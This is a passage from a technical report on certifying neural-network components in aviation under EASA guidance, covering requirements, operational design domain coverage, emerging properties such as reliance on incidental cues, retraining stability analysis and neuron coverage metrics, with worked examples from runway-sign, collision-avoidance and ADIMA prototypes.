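Each of these requirements needs an engineering reason. The symmetry requirement, for example, is right only if the aircraft can climb as well as it can descend. Testers can look for counterexamples, and researchers have proved some properties of this kind for collision-avoidance networks.

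However, a model can satisfy all of these properties and still be useless. One that estimated the same plausible weight on every flight would satisfy the bound and the monotonicity requirement, and a sign detector that never reported anything would be invariant. It can also be hard to define the set of inputs a property covers. "All images taken in fog" is not a condition on pixels in the way that "all images within 10% of this one in brightness" is. Gariel and colleagues give the similar example of requiring a network to perform well in any weather, which they consider difficult or impossible to specify formally. A complete set of requirements for the sign detector would therefore need thresholds to make it useful, as well as properties to exclude some kinds of absurd behaviour.

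### Requirements on the model under LM-02

Requirements on the network itself come under EASA's objective LM-02, which applies to the preparation for training. The applicant, usually the manufacturer, writes down what kind of model it will train, how, and what the result must achieve. For the sign detector, the main entries might look like this:

| Subject | Possible requirement |
|---|---|
| Model family | A single-stage convolutional network with at most 20 layers |
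| Loss function | A weighted sum of position and classification errors, with a stated link to the share of signs missed |
| Bias and variance | Average error on the training data below 1%; results from five repeated trainings within half a percentage point of one another |
| Stability | Camera noise of up to three brightness levels moves no corner of the reported box by more than two pixels |
| Robustness | At least 85% of signs found in heavy snow |
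| Expected performance | Separate figures for the training, validation and test sets |

The list in LM-02 also includes the learning algorithm, the activation functions (the φ of each unit), the starting weights, the settings of the training program, its hardware and software, and how far people can explain the model's results. The applicant must confirm that the model can't keep learning in service.

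EASA wants developers to describe how the loss relates to the performance metric, because training reduces the loss but the safety assessment depends on the metric. Suppose one network places every sign 1 metre from its true position, and another is exact 98% of the time but 40 metres off in the remaining 2%. The second network has the lower loss if the loss is the average error (0.8 against 1), but the first has the lower loss if it is the average squared error (1 against 32). If the system tolerates errors of up to 5 metres, only the first network is acceptable, so a developer who trained on the average error would be optimising for the wrong one.

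A model family has high bias if it is too simple for the task, so that it is wrong in the same way whatever sample of data it learns from. It has high variance if it follows its sample so closely that a different one would have produced a noticeably different model. EASA suggests estimating both for the model family by training repeatedly on different parts of the data. For the selected model, though, EASA measures bias as the mean of the error on the training data and variance as the statistical variance of that error. The repeated trainings are more useful evidence, because a network that had memorised every training image would score zero on both measures for the selected model, although it is the textbook case of high variance.

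The applicant, not EASA, defines and documents all of the levels, which generally depend on the use case. The guidance on LM-02 adds that the disturbances used to test stability should be representative of the ODD, so the three brightness levels in the table would have to come from measurements of the camera. No corresponding rule covers the two pixels by which the output may move.

Dalla Corte (2026), in *Safety Process for AI-based Application*, a master's thesis written with Leonardo Helicopters, proposes general levels for models that estimate a quantity. They limit the exceedance rate, the share of outputs whose error is larger than a safety threshold τ:

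ExR(τ) = (number of samples with |error| > τ) / (number of samples)

If a misleading output can have major effects, its rate on the whole test set may be at most 5% minus ε, where ε is a margin for worse performance in operation. In "critical" regions of the ODD, where errors are most frequent or data are scarce, the limit is 7.5%. For minor effects, the corresponding limits are 10% minus ε and 15%.

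A separate limit for the weak regions is useful, but the chosen numbers have little justification. Dalla Corte calls them ambitious for the state of the art yet achievable, and defends the looser local limit by the short time an aircraft spends in such conditions. That argument works for rare gusts but not for an operator based at a foggy airport. The local limit also has no margin ε, even though the evidence is thinnest in these regions. In a region with 40 test samples, the 7.5% limit allows three exceedances, and a model with a true exceedance rate of 18% would meet it about one time in 20. Dalla Corte does not present the limits as sufficient and expects monitors, fallback functions and operational limits to supply the rest.

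A better justification starts from the failure the system must avoid. Suppose that needless automatic braking while taxiing counts as a major failure, so that it may happen about once in 100,000 flight hours. The aircraft taxis for 15 minutes per flight hour, the camera takes ten frames a second, and the brakes act only after five false detections in a row. That makes 9,000 frames per flight hour. If false detections in successive frames were independent, with probability p each, the requirement would be roughly

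9,000 × p⁵ ≤ 10⁻⁵, or p ≤ 1.6%.

Errors are unlikely to be independent, however, because a red truck that causes a false detection in one frame will probably cause another in the next. If false detections always came in runs of five, there would be 1,800 × p runs per flight hour, and p could be no higher than about 1 in 180 million. The same system target can therefore produce a requirement that is easy or hopeless to meet, depending on how errors are assumed to cluster. An applicant who wants to justify a level has to measure that clustering, or feed realistic errors into a simulation of the whole system and measure how many it tolerates.

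Levels of this kind are often derived requirements, and EASA lists LM-02 as one source of such requirements. EASA's objective DA-08 requires applicants to pass derived requirements to the safety assessment. DA-08 partly replaces the DO-178C objective that Dmitriev and colleagues could not meet directly, but it covers only requirements that engineers have written down.

### Counting combinations of conditions

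The runway-sign prototype has explicit data requirements, so it is possible to calculate how many combinations of conditions a test would have to cover.

| Parameter | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Airport | San Francisco, Boston, San Diego | 3 |
| Weather | Fair, rain, snow, fog | 4 |
| Time of day | Morning, afternoon, dusk, dawn | 4 |
| Distance to the sign | 10–12, 12–14, 14–16 m | 3 |
| Camera height | 1.0–1.3, 1.3–1.6, 1.6–1.9 m | 3 |
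| Lateral offset | 0–0.7, 0.7–1.4, 1.4–2 m | 3 |

These values allow 3 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,296 full combinations. Each image represents one combination, so the 552 images in the published trace table cover at most 43% of them.

Under objective LM-16, EASA expects less than this. The applicant should evaluate the model's performance "with a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters", which most naturally means that every value of each parameter should appear with every value of every other parameter. There are 166 such pairs of values here. One image covers 15 of them, including, for example, snow with dawn, snow with Boston and dawn with Boston. A well-chosen set of a few dozen images could cover all 166.

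EASA gives no reason for choosing pairs, but there is a good practical one. If testers covered only single values, all the snow images could come from the afternoon, and a network that failed in snow at dawn would pass. Covering every full combination quickly becomes impossible, since ten parameters with four values each have about a million full combinations but only 720 pairs. Software testers have long used pairs for the same reason, having found that many faults depend on only one or two conditions. Pairs also suit EASA's concept of a corner case. In Dalla Corte's adaptation of the definition, a corner case is a situation that is rare on at least two parameters at once, so a pair is the smallest combination that can contain one.

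The trace table does not show whether the 552 images cover the pairs. It counts each tag separately, and tags that each occur often enough may never occur together. There are 48 images with snow and 72 from the afternoon, but possibly none from a snowy afternoon. Distance and camera height have only one tag each, which applies to all 552 images whatever the range, and lateral offset does not appear, so 126 of the 166 pairs cannot be checked from the table even in principle. Tagging each image with all six values and counting them together would easily fix this.

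Some pairs also make little sense, such as snow in San Diego, where it practically never falls. A simulator can still produce the image, which may be useful if the airport matters only as a background. Otherwise the developer should exclude the pair and record the reason.

Even complete pair coverage can miss failures that need three conditions. For example, glare from a wet sign may hide the characters only when rain, dawn and a large lateral offset occur together. The test set could cover each pair of these conditions in separate images and never show the glare. The prototype's parameters have 732 such three-way combinations. A single image per pair also provides almost no evidence about an error rate. The pairs cover only the ranges on the list, which omits night even though aircraft also taxi at night.

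### The DLR framework for defining an ODD

EASA leaves the method for determining the parameters to the applicant. The framework by Werner and colleagues provides the steps. Engineers first describe how people will use the system. They then define the conditions in which the whole system operates, divide its functions among its components, and derive an ODD for each ML constituent. Finally, they choose the network's inputs.

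A table lists the conditions, in a format adapted from a standard for automated driving. Each row gives an attribute, such as the vertical speed of the other aircraft, and the values that are included or excluded. The rows are grouped into fixed scenery, the environment, and moving objects. The constituent's ODD has another group for conditions that come from other parts of the system, such as sensor errors. Additional columns record which sensor supplies each value and how the values are distributed.

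Engineers then refine the first draft. They examine the sensors, draw a diagram of the objects in the scene and their relations, and search standards and existing datasets for anything they have overlooked. They also translate attributes into the form the network receives. For a network that advises pilots to climb or descend, absolute altitude becomes the difference in altitude between two aircraft. If each aircraft can change altitude at 5,000 feet per minute and the network looks 60 seconds ahead, the relevant difference is up to 10,000 feet.

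The resulting ODD for vertical advice has 16 attributes. The team also reports 16 for horizontal advice, though its table lists 18. It compares these ODDs with one for the same use case from MLEAP, a European research project on approving machine learning, which has six attributes. The additions include the type of aircraft and how fast it can turn. Werner and colleagues point out that if the ODD didn't specify the type of aircraft, the dataset could include helicopters, which move differently from aeroplanes.

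The team named some conditions without dealing with them. The diagram led them to add the pilot's reaction time, but they set it to zero, in line with earlier research. At 3,200 feet per minute, a two-second delay uses up more than 100 feet. They also assumed that satellite positioning has no error. These assumptions are acceptable for a demonstration, and the table at least makes them visible to a reviewer. The distribution column contains only constants because the team plans to complete it after collecting the data. However, if they take the distributions from the dataset, they cannot use them to check whether the dataset matches real operations.

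The team acknowledges that the format also can't express conditions that depend on one another or change over time. If a certain range of speeds occurs only under certain flight rules, the table still allows every combination of speed and flight rules. EASA's guidance lets the range of one parameter depend on another, so developers will need a richer notation for complex systems.

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, also from DLR, use such dependencies to reduce the number of combinations to test. Their example is a vertical collision-avoidance system with 100 ranges of altitude difference, 32 of the aircraft's own vertical speed and 60 of the time until the aircraft are closest. This makes 192,000 combinations. If the other aircraft flies level, and the aircraft can climb or descend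 at up to 3,200 feet per minute (53.3 feet per second), a near collision within τ seconds is possible only up to an altitude difference of

h(τ) = min(1,500 ft, 100 ft + 53.3 ft/s × τ),

where 100 feet is the separation that counts as a near collision and 1,500 feet is the limit of the ODD. With ten seconds left, differences above 633 feet no longer matter. The team also removes encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart. That leaves 76,416 combinations.

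An existing dataset of 1.97 million rows covered only 2,001 of these combinations, or 2.62%. The earlier simulations that produced it were not designed for coverage, but the result still shows that a dataset's size is a poor measure of its completeness. The method also lists the missing combinations, which engineers can use to generate new test scenarios.

Stefani and colleagues require every remaining combination to be covered, which is stricter than the pairwise coverage in LM-16. The original 192,000 combinations contain only 11,120 pairs. They base their reading on another part of EASA's guidance, which requires test data to cover the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". EASA does not define the necessary level, so both readings are possible. Full coverage is feasible and clearly better for three numerical inputs and a fast simulator, but it is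 usually infeasible for camera images. They also concede that a combination counts as covered after a single sample, whether or not the network answers correctly.

The reduction is less conservative than described. It removes diverging encounters as non-critical, but they are non-critical only if the network gives sensible advice. If an aircraft is below another and descending, a wrong instruction to climb would turn it towards the other aircraft, and a test set without such encounters could not reveal the error. The reduction also merges the nine possible values of the previous advice into one, although the system uses that value to keep its advice consistent. It would be safer to exclude only states that cannot occur, and to test the harmless-looking ones at least sparsely.

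### Whether a list of parameters is complete

Under the DLR format, an attribute missing from the table is assumed not to affect the system, and the developer has to validate that assumption. But nobody can validate an assumption about a condition they have not thought of. Gariel and colleagues ask for an exhaustive list of external conditions and the proportions in which they occur, but they also expect developers to add requirements as they encounter new situations.

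Part of this problem can be solved for a collision-avoidance network. The network receives only a handful of numbers, and nothing else can change its output, so a list of those numbers covers everything that influences its behaviour. Turning ability and pilot reaction time don't change the output, but they determine whether the advice is right. Engineers can examine them with flight dynamics and existing standards, much as they would for a conventional system.

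A camera's inputs are pixels, but a list of pixels is useless as a description of operating conditions. Parameters such as weather, distance and time of day summarise those conditions, but anything they leave out can still reach the network through the image. The six parameters of the runway-sign data leave out dirt on the sign, the sign's own lighting, parked vehicles in front of it and blur from the aircraft's movement. Engineers could find these omissions by tracing the signal path, as Werner and colleagues recommend, following the light from its source to the sign, through the air and the windscreen, and into the lens and the sensor. This works less well for the background, and EASA accepts that it is impossible to codify every possible background in an image.

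EASA anticipates that experts on the system and on the ML constituent will review the parameters. Werner and colleagues add applicable standards and further datasets. Such a review can find omissions but cannot show that none remain, and Dalla Corte warns that experts may overlook factors that the network responds to.

Developers can test the list of parameters more sharply with further datasets, such as images collected at airports that played no part in the project. If the list covers everything that matters, the network's error rate for a given combination, such as fog at dawn from 12 metres, should be about the same in every dataset. A clear difference means that something outside the list affects the network. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both datasets may lack the same condition, particularly if both come from simulators that draw only clean signs.

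Developers can also respond to a weakness by narrowing the ODD. EASA permits them to limit it to conditions in which the model meets its requirements, and Dalla Corte would require them to either narrow it or return to development when a critical region fails. A sign detector that performs badly in fog could then pass once fog was excluded. This is reasonable if another component can recognise fog and switch the detector off. Narrowing the ODD does not protect against a condition that nobody has identified, because developers cannot exclude it or build a sensor for it.

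One way around this is to train a second model to recognise inputs that do not resemble the development data. EASA describes such a discriminator for checking datasets, and Dalla Corte considers one for use in flight. Such a model doesn't depend on an expert's list of parameters, but someone must choose the examples of unfamiliar images it learns from. The requirement to detect any image unlike those used in development is also no easier to write as a condition on pixels than the requirement for the sign.

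## Behaviour that training adds without a requirement

Thresholds, data requirements and properties leave much of a network's behaviour unspecified. A sign detector could meet all of them and still use the grass beside the taxiway to decide whether a red shape is a sign, because most signs in its training images stood on grass. An emerging property is a behaviour like this, which comes from the data and training without being required.

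Behaviour that training adds resembles a derived requirement, such as the ten-second rule in the fuel program, except that nobody decides on it. The developer has nothing to send to the safety assessment until someone discovers that the network uses the grass.

Behaviour that training adds without a requirement has no separate lines of code that a reviewer could delete, and it may appear only later. Cofer explains in *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns*, a 2022 conference talk, that an input unlike any in training can set off a new pattern of activity in the units and lead to a dangerous output.

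Researchers on large language models use "emergence" for abilities, such as arithmetic, that appear in large models but not in smaller ones. Emerging properties in the avionics sense do not depend on size, and a network with a single hidden layer can have them. Some can be useful, for example if a detector happened to ignore dirt on the lens.

### Reliance on incidental cues

Training lowers the loss by using any feature that predicts the labels, even one unrelated to the task. For a sign detector, such a feature could be the grass, the terminal building of a particular airport, or the unnaturally sharp edges that a flight simulator draws around a sign. If the test images come from the same airports and simulator, these features predict the labels there too, and the score stays high.

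An experiment in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* shows how strong such a dependence can be. The networks use images from a simulated camera on the wing to estimate an aircraft's distance from the runway's centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. All the images show the same runway. The developers trained four networks, each on about 45,000 images from a different lighting condition, and a fifth on all the images. The table gives the mean squared error of the two outputs combined.

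| Trained on | Tested in the morning | Afternoon | Overcast | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Overcast | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

The morning network's error is 45 times as large on night images as on morning images. Some of that increase comes from night images being harder to read, as even the night network's error on them is 21.6. The reverse test is clearer, because the night network's error is about 70 on morning images, where the morning network's is 2.3. Those images therefore contain information that the night network could not use. The runway has the same shape at all hours, but these networks evidently depend on details of its appearance that change with the light. Overall brightness does not explain this, because the developers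 shifted every image to the same average brightness before training.

Training on all four conditions removes most of the problem. The fifth network does nearly as well by day as the specialised networks, and better at night than the night network. However, this worked because someone had already identified lighting as a factor and labelled the images by it. Nobody can tell from these results whether the fifth network also depends on the markings or surroundings of that one runway, because every test image contains them.

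Testers can check whether the network relies on a suspected cue by changing only that cue. For example, they could place the same sign on grass, concrete and snow in a simulator and compare the outputs. If the output changes, the network depends on the background, even if none of the outputs is wrong. Examining the network's internals may suggest cues that nobody had suspected.

### Confident outputs on unfamiliar inputs

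A classifier can only output one of the classes it was trained on. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes this problem in ADIMA, a prototype that identifies the type of device connected to an aircraft computer. The system measures how the device's voltage varies with current, and a small network assigns the resulting curve to one of four LED colours. The team measured 20 LEDs of each colour 20 times each, which gave 1,600 curves for training and validation.

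The network classified all of these correctly. The team then gave it curves from 20 electric motors and from ports with nothing connected. It could only answer with a colour, so it got every one wrong, mostly with 100% confidence. It named the right colour 83.3% of the time on LEDs the team had artificially aged with too much current.

The confidence figure comes from the last layer, called softmax. The network computes a score z for each colour and converts the four scores into percentages that add up to 100:

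pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃) + exp(z₄)]

ADIMA's classifier gives the first colour a confidence of 61% when the scores are 2, 1, 0 and 0, and 99.995% when they are ten times as large. The classifier has one hidden layer of units that replace negative sums with zero, so its scores change at a constant rate once the input is far enough from the training data. The gap between the highest score and the others therefore usually keeps growing as the input moves further away. As a result, very high confidence can mean that the input closely resembles the training data or that it is very different from it.

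Luettig and colleagues first tried to fix this with several networks trained together, an extra "garbage" class, and networks that made only yes-or-no decisions. None of these detected unfamiliar devices reliably. An autoencoder worked better. This second network compresses the curve into two numbers and rebuilds it from them, which works well only for curves like those in its training data. The system rejects a device if the rebuilt curve differs too much from the original.

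| Connected device | Typical reconstruction error |
|---|---|
| Intact LED | 0.00006 |
| Aged LED that still works | 0.0001 |
| Broken LED | 0.001 |
| Unknown device | 0.1 |
| Nothing | 10 |

The autoencoder detected all the motors because an unknown device produces an error more than 1,000 times that of an intact LED. It was much worse at telling aged LEDs from new ones, since the errors of aged and intact LEDs differ by less than a factor of two. It misclassified 14% of the new LEDs as aged and 16.5% of the aged LEDs as new.

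### Abrupt changes between training points

Training constrains a network's output at the examples and leaves it free in between. Suppose the correct output is 0 for an input of 0.4 and 1 for an input of 0.6. With r for the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, both of these two-unit networks fit the examples exactly:

f(x) = 5 · r(x − 0.4) − 5 · r(x − 0.6)

g(x) = 1000 · r(x − 0.5) − 1000 · r(x − 0.501)

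The output of f rises evenly from one example to the other. The output of g stays at 0 until the input reaches 0.5, then climbs to 1 as the input increases by another thousandth. Three more units could add a narrow spike to 10 in the output, and the loss on the examples would still be zero. Training rarely produces weights as large as 1,000, but a deep network can be as steep without them, because five layers that each multiply a difference by four together multiply it by 1,024.

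A network that advises pilots in an encounter has to switch from "climb" to "descend" somewhere, so an abrupt change in its output is not always a fault. But it may switch in the wrong place, or wrongly advise "descend" in a small pocket of states surrounded by states where climbing is right. A test set can easily miss such a pocket, especially if it covers as few combinations of conditions as the existing data in the DLR study of vertical collision avoidance.

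For a network with a few numerical inputs, testers can step from one training example to a neighbouring one in, say, 1,000 small steps and look for outputs outside the range of the two endpoints. Paul and colleagues point to work by Späth and Daw, who look for unintended behaviour by analysing unseen points within the operating conditions. Images need a different approach, because halfway between two photographs lies a double exposure that no camera would record. There, testers can move the simulated camera or the sun in small steps instead. (An attacker can also search for such weak points deliberately, which makes them adversarial inputs.)

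### Differences between networks trained alike

If many networks fit the same examples, chance decides which one the developer gets. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many networks that score equally well on test data from the usual source but behave differently elsewhere. They trained one image classifier 50 times and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. The 50 networks were almost equally accurate on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied far more on pixelated images. Networks that read eye scans showed a similar pattern on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data.

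Aviation prototypes have since shown comparable differences, though in less controlled conditions. The morning, afternoon and overcast networks in the runway study all have errors between 1.2 and 4.7 by day, but between 69 and 103 at night. A developer could not have predicted from any daytime test which network would be worst at night. In the runway-sign prototype, both networks scored at or near 100% on their own test images. Yet Dmitriev and colleagues found that the boxes the two networks drew around the same signs overlapped, on average, over only 66% of their combined area.

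The runway networks differed in their training images as well as their seed, and the sign detectors also differed in design. These results therefore show that networks with similar scores can behave differently, but not how much of the difference is due to chance, which a developer can find out by retraining.

### What LM-11 asks for and how to test it

Under EASA's objective LM-11, the applicant provides "an analysis on the stability of the learning algorithms". This analysis examines how much the trained network changes when something in its development changes slightly. EASA's examples of such changes are replaced data points, noise, labelling errors, random starting weights, the optimisation method and the tuning of settings. A separate objective, LM-12, covers how a finished network reacts to small changes in its input.

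EASA does not say how to measure the effect or how large it may be. A reasonable test would train several batches of networks and change one thing in each:

| Batch | What changes | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing, not even the seed | Variation caused by the training hardware |
| Seeds | Starting weights and order of examples | The part played by chance |
| Data | 5% of the images, replaced with others from the same conditions | Dependence on particular images |
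| Labels | 1% of the labels, deliberately made wrong | Sensitivity to labelling mistakes |
| Settings | Step size and length of training, within the range the developer considered | Dependence on tuning |

The developer then has to compare individual outputs as well as average accuracy. Suppose two sign detectors each miss 20 of 1,000 signs. If they miss the same 20, they never disagree. If they miss different ones, they disagree on 40 images. Both detectors are 98% accurate either way, but only in the second case does chance decide which signs the aircraft will miss. For two networks f and g and N test images, the disagreement is

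D = (number of images on which f and g give different answers) / N

Ten networks give 45 pairs to compare. As with accuracy, the developer should calculate D separately for each combination of conditions in the operational design domain (ODD). For numerical outputs, such as a distance, the spread of the ten answers to each image serves the same purpose.

Measuring disagreement doesn't require labelled images, so the developer can run the ten networks on thousands of pictures from new airports and look at those on which they differ. When only one answer can be right and two networks differ, at least one of them is wrong. Their average error rate is therefore at least half their disagreement rate, D/2, so a disagreement of 6% on night images means an average error of at least 3%. Low disagreement doesn't show that the error is low, because if all ten networks learned to rely on the grass, they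 will agree and be wrong together.

Ten networks may also be too few. If one training run in ten produces a behaviour, there is a 35% chance that none of the ten networks will have it, and still a 4% chance with 30 networks.

The neighbouring objective LM-07-SL requires evidence that the training process is reproducible. On deterministic hardware, fixing the seed makes training produce the same network each time. That network is still arbitrary, and reproducing it is no evidence that it is a good choice among the networks other seeds would have produced.

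The aircraft carries only one of these networks, frozen and tested, but the others are still relevant because tests cannot cover everything the chosen network might encounter. Comparing the networks helps show where the requirements and data fail to determine the answer, and the developer can concentrate further tests of the chosen network there. The comparison also matters for later updates. If retraining tends to change the behaviour in fog, evidence about the old network in fog is a poor guide to the new one.

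According to Luettig and colleagues, LM-11 does not apply at Level D, and Levels B and C differ mainly in how independent the reviewers must be. This suggests that a Level C applicant will have to provide the analysis.

### Intent, correctness and innocuity

LM-11 can uncover emerging properties, but an assurance case also needs an argument that those that remain are harmless. The Overarching Properties, which Paul and colleagues use for their Level A runway system, include such a claim. The three properties, developed by a working group with NASA and the FAA, are intent (the defined behaviour is correct and complete), correctness (the product follows the defined behaviour under foreseeable operating conditions) and innocuity (any part of the product that the defined behaviour does not require "has no unacceptable impact").

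Suppose a sign detector depends on grass, and every sign in the test set stands on grass. The requirement to find 98% of the signs is sensible, so intent may hold. The detector meets it in the tests, so the evidence for correctness also looks good. Only innocuity requires the developer to examine what else the detector does and what could result. An emerging property can also cause errors that count against correctness, but only if the test data trigger them.

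Innocuity requires the consequences of unrequested behaviour to be acceptable. It does not require the product to be free of such behaviour, which nobody could show for a network. The word "part" in the definition is still hard to apply because, as Paul and colleagues recognise, a network has no separate part for unrequested behaviour.

They therefore base their argument on failure conditions. The developer identifies every way the network could contribute to an unacceptable effect and mitigates each one through a requirement on the network's software or on a component that uses its output. They count even a wrong answer to a normal but previously unseen image as a failure condition, although any network can be expected to give some wrong answers. They conclude that if the developer has mitigated every failure condition, no part of the component can have an unacceptable effect.

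The logic is sound, but it requires a complete list, and Paul and colleagues concede that completeness is hard to prove for systems that operate in the real world. Their example, which they describe as not exhaustive, includes two failure conditions for the network: sensitivity to disturbances absent from the training data, and inputs outside the range of those data. To address the first, the training data must exercise all *known* variations that could affect the output, which by definition excludes any emerging property that nobody has found.

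Starting from the outputs can reduce the dependence on a complete list. A sign detector can be wrong in only a few ways, such as missing a sign, reporting one that is not there, or naming the wrong type. Safety engineers can work out the effect of each error without knowing whether grass, a truck or fog caused it. If the worst output is harmless in every situation, little more is needed to show innocuity. At Level C, however, some wrong output can have major effects, so the developer also has to show that it will be rare or that something else will stop it.

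The evidence for that can only be indirect. It would include the retraining comparison, tests that change one cue at a time, samples taken between training points, and an explanation for every unusual error. The value of each depends on how thoroughly the developer searched, so the developer should record what it searched for, how it searched, and what it found. A search that covered only the ODD parameters already on the list would be weak evidence, because the same people chose both the list and the search.

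### The properties and EASA's guidance applied to ADIMA

Luettig and colleagues tried both approaches on ADIMA. The system could control ordinary cabin lights, at Level D, or emergency lights, at Level A. Its safety assessment shows that the consequences of a wrong answer can vary widely within one small component. Confusing two LED colours has no safety effect. Reporting a working LED as broken is minor, because it only leads to early maintenance. Reporting a dark LED as intact is major. Identifying another device as an LED is potentially catastrophic, because it could start a fire.

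The classifier's tendency to label motors as LEDs therefore falls into the worst category, and its perfect validation score did not reveal the problem. The team concluded that the software could not rely on the classifier alone, so they put the autoencoder in front of it to pass on only curves that resemble the training data.

The evidence is weaker for the major failure. ADIMA's requirements limit undetected bad LEDs to less than 1%, but the team had only four physically broken LEDs to test with. Even an autoencoder that missed half of all broken LEDs would catch all four about one time in 16. To support a 1% limit with 95% confidence, the autoencoder would have to catch 299 broken LEDs out of 299. The same requirement gives a figure of 5% for false alarms about an LED's health. The team accepted that the autoencoder classified 14% of new LEDs as aged, reasoning that manufacturing differences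 may give some new LEDs a short life. It also accepted the aged LEDs classified as new, because they still lit up. Both are plausible, but almost any result can be explained once it is known, so the team should have written these explanations into the requirement beforehand.

The team found another emerging property by accident. While testing the effect of temperature, it discovered that its samples included a different type of green LED, whose curve resembled that of a blue one. The classifier classified it as blue, and the autoencoder accepted it. The team had drawn up a long list of ODD parameters and collected extra data for cable length and temperature, but an unintended variation in a component revealed the problem.

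For innocuity, Luettig and colleagues listed the possible sources of unintended behaviour: instability, poor generalisation, unfamiliar inputs, data that drift over time, and gaps in the data or the ODD. Their argument requires tests with noise, an analysis of which inputs affect the result most, and an explanation of every outlier. They then marked the points that could defeat the argument: nobody can show that the ODD is complete, there is no accepted measure of how much test data is enough, and the developers cannot be sure they have thought of every source of unintended behaviour. Recording these doubts is a strength of the method, because a checklist of activities would not necessarily include them.

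The team left 13 objectives in EASA's guidance uncovered and considers seven of them inapplicable to the Level D version, including LM-11, the objectives on generalisation, and DM-08, which calls for reassessing the ODD. These are largely the objectives that would have revealed unrequested behaviour, and the emergency lighting would need them. For example, without the retraining that LM-11 implies, nobody knows whether another autoencoder trained on the same curves would also have accepted the green LED. The guidance was an imperfect fit anyway, as Luettig and colleagues classified ADIMA as Level 3B because it works out of the crew's sight, and Issue 2 of the concept paper does not cover Level 3.

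### What to do with a property once it is found

The developer can treat an identified emerging property much like a derived requirement and report it under EASA's objective DA-08, or under IMP-03 if it arises during implementation. The developer should first describe the property so that a safety engineer who knows nothing about networks can understand it. The description should be as specific as "reports a motor as an LED", because "low accuracy on unfamiliar data" is too vague to assess.

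The developer then has to establish where the property occurs, by varying the conditions around the case in which it first appeared. With that information, the safety engineers can judge its effect on the aircraft. Smith, Denney and Pai, in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, propose a set of categories for the ways in which learned elements can contribute to hazards, which could make this translation more systematic. For the two properties found in ADIMA, the record might look like this:

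| | Green LED reported as blue | Motor reported as an LED |
|---|---|---|
| Description | One type of green LED has a curve like that of a blue LED, and both networks accept it as blue | The classifier gives every motor an LED colour, mostly with 100% confidence |
| Where it occurs | Found in one type; other types need measuring | All 20 motors tested, and also empty ports |
| Worst effect | Wrong colour, no safety effect | Possible fire, catastrophic |
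| Response | Accept it, or allow only listed LED types | Block such inputs, and test the blocking as part of the ML constituent |

The first of three possible responses is to try to remove the property, usually by changing the data and training again. Adding images of signs on concrete should make a detector less dependent on grass. Changing the data would probably not help with the green LED, because the network can barely distinguish two devices with nearly the same curve. Retraining also produces a new network, which may have lost one emerging property and gained another, so the developer has to repeat the search. EASA warns that returning to training may invalidate the test data and make a new, independent set necessary.

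Restricting the ODD is often quicker. A rule allowing only listed LED types to be fitted would exclude the ambiguous one, and a mechanic can follow it. Excluding signs on concrete would be harder because, as with fog, something on board would have to recognise the condition.

The developer can also accept the property if the safety assessment shows that its effect is tolerable. The record should then include the network version and the assumption behind the decision. Reporting a green LED as blue, for example, is acceptable only while the colour of the cabin lights carries no safety information. If an airline later wanted to mark the way to the exits in green, the safety engineers would have to reassess this behaviour.

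## What can be measured and traced inside the network

Testing software from the outside reveals unrequested behaviour only if an input happens to trigger it. With conventional software, engineers can also measure which parts of the program the tests have exercised. Since 2017, researchers have proposed similar measurements for neural networks, while others have tried to find out what individual units do. If either approach were reliable, it could supply some of the evidence that Level C requires and that a network's code cannot provide.

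### What structural coverage finds in ordinary code

Suppose the low-fuel program has 400 statements and the tests written from its requirements execute 388 of them. The engineers have to explain the other twelve. Three keep the last valid fuel flow when the sensor fails. A requirement covers this, but nobody wrote a test for it, so the testers add one. Four convert pounds to kilograms for aircraft with older gauges. The conversion is necessary, but no requirement mentions it, so the engineers write one. The last five switch the warning off when a maintenance laptop sends a certain code. A programmer added them for debugging and forgot to remove them, so the engineers take them out.

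The main loop of a network's program offers nothing comparable to find:

```
for each layer:
    for each unit i in the layer:
        s = bias[i]
        for each input j:
            s = s + weight[i][j] * x[j]
        y[i] = max(0, s)
    x = y
```

Processing one image executes every line. This would be true even if all the weights were zero and the network gave the same answer to every image. Decision coverage, which DO-178C adds at Level B, requires the tests to take both outcomes of each branch. Even if the programmer wrote the maximum as a branch, almost any image would cover both outcomes, because it would produce both positive and negative sums.

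The behaviour is in the weights. Take two versions of a unit that receives the redness of a patch and the greenness of the ground around it, with r again replacing negative numbers with zero:

u = r(red − 0.5)

v = r(red + 0.8 · green − 0.5)

For a sign with a redness of 0.9 on grey concrete, u and v both give 0.4. For a rusty drain cover with a redness of 0.2 on bright grass, u gives 0 and v gives 0.5, so v responds more strongly to the drain cover than to the sign. Both versions run the same code, and the test on concrete covers all of it.

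### Neuron coverage and its variants

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, proposed counting units instead of statements. Neuron coverage ("neuron" is another word for unit) is the share of units whose output exceeds a threshold t for at least one test:

NC(T) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x ∈ T}| / |N|

Here T is the set of tests and N is the set of units. The formula in *DeepXplore* reads "for all" inputs, but the paper's text and later work such as *RobOT* (2021) make clear that one input is enough. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) treats the measure as the counterpart of statement coverage.

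Neuron coverage has a similar weakness. The sign on concrete activates both u and v, so coverage is 100% in either case and does not reveal the dependence on grass. Ma and colleagues therefore proposed finer criteria, which *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) lists. Most of them start from the lowest and highest output of each unit on the training data.

| Criterion | Formula |
|---|---|
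| k-multisection coverage | Divide each unit's training range into k equal sections; sections reached / (k × number of units) |
| Boundary coverage | (Units driven below their range + units driven above it) / (2 × number of units) |
| Strong activation coverage | Units driven above their range / number of units |
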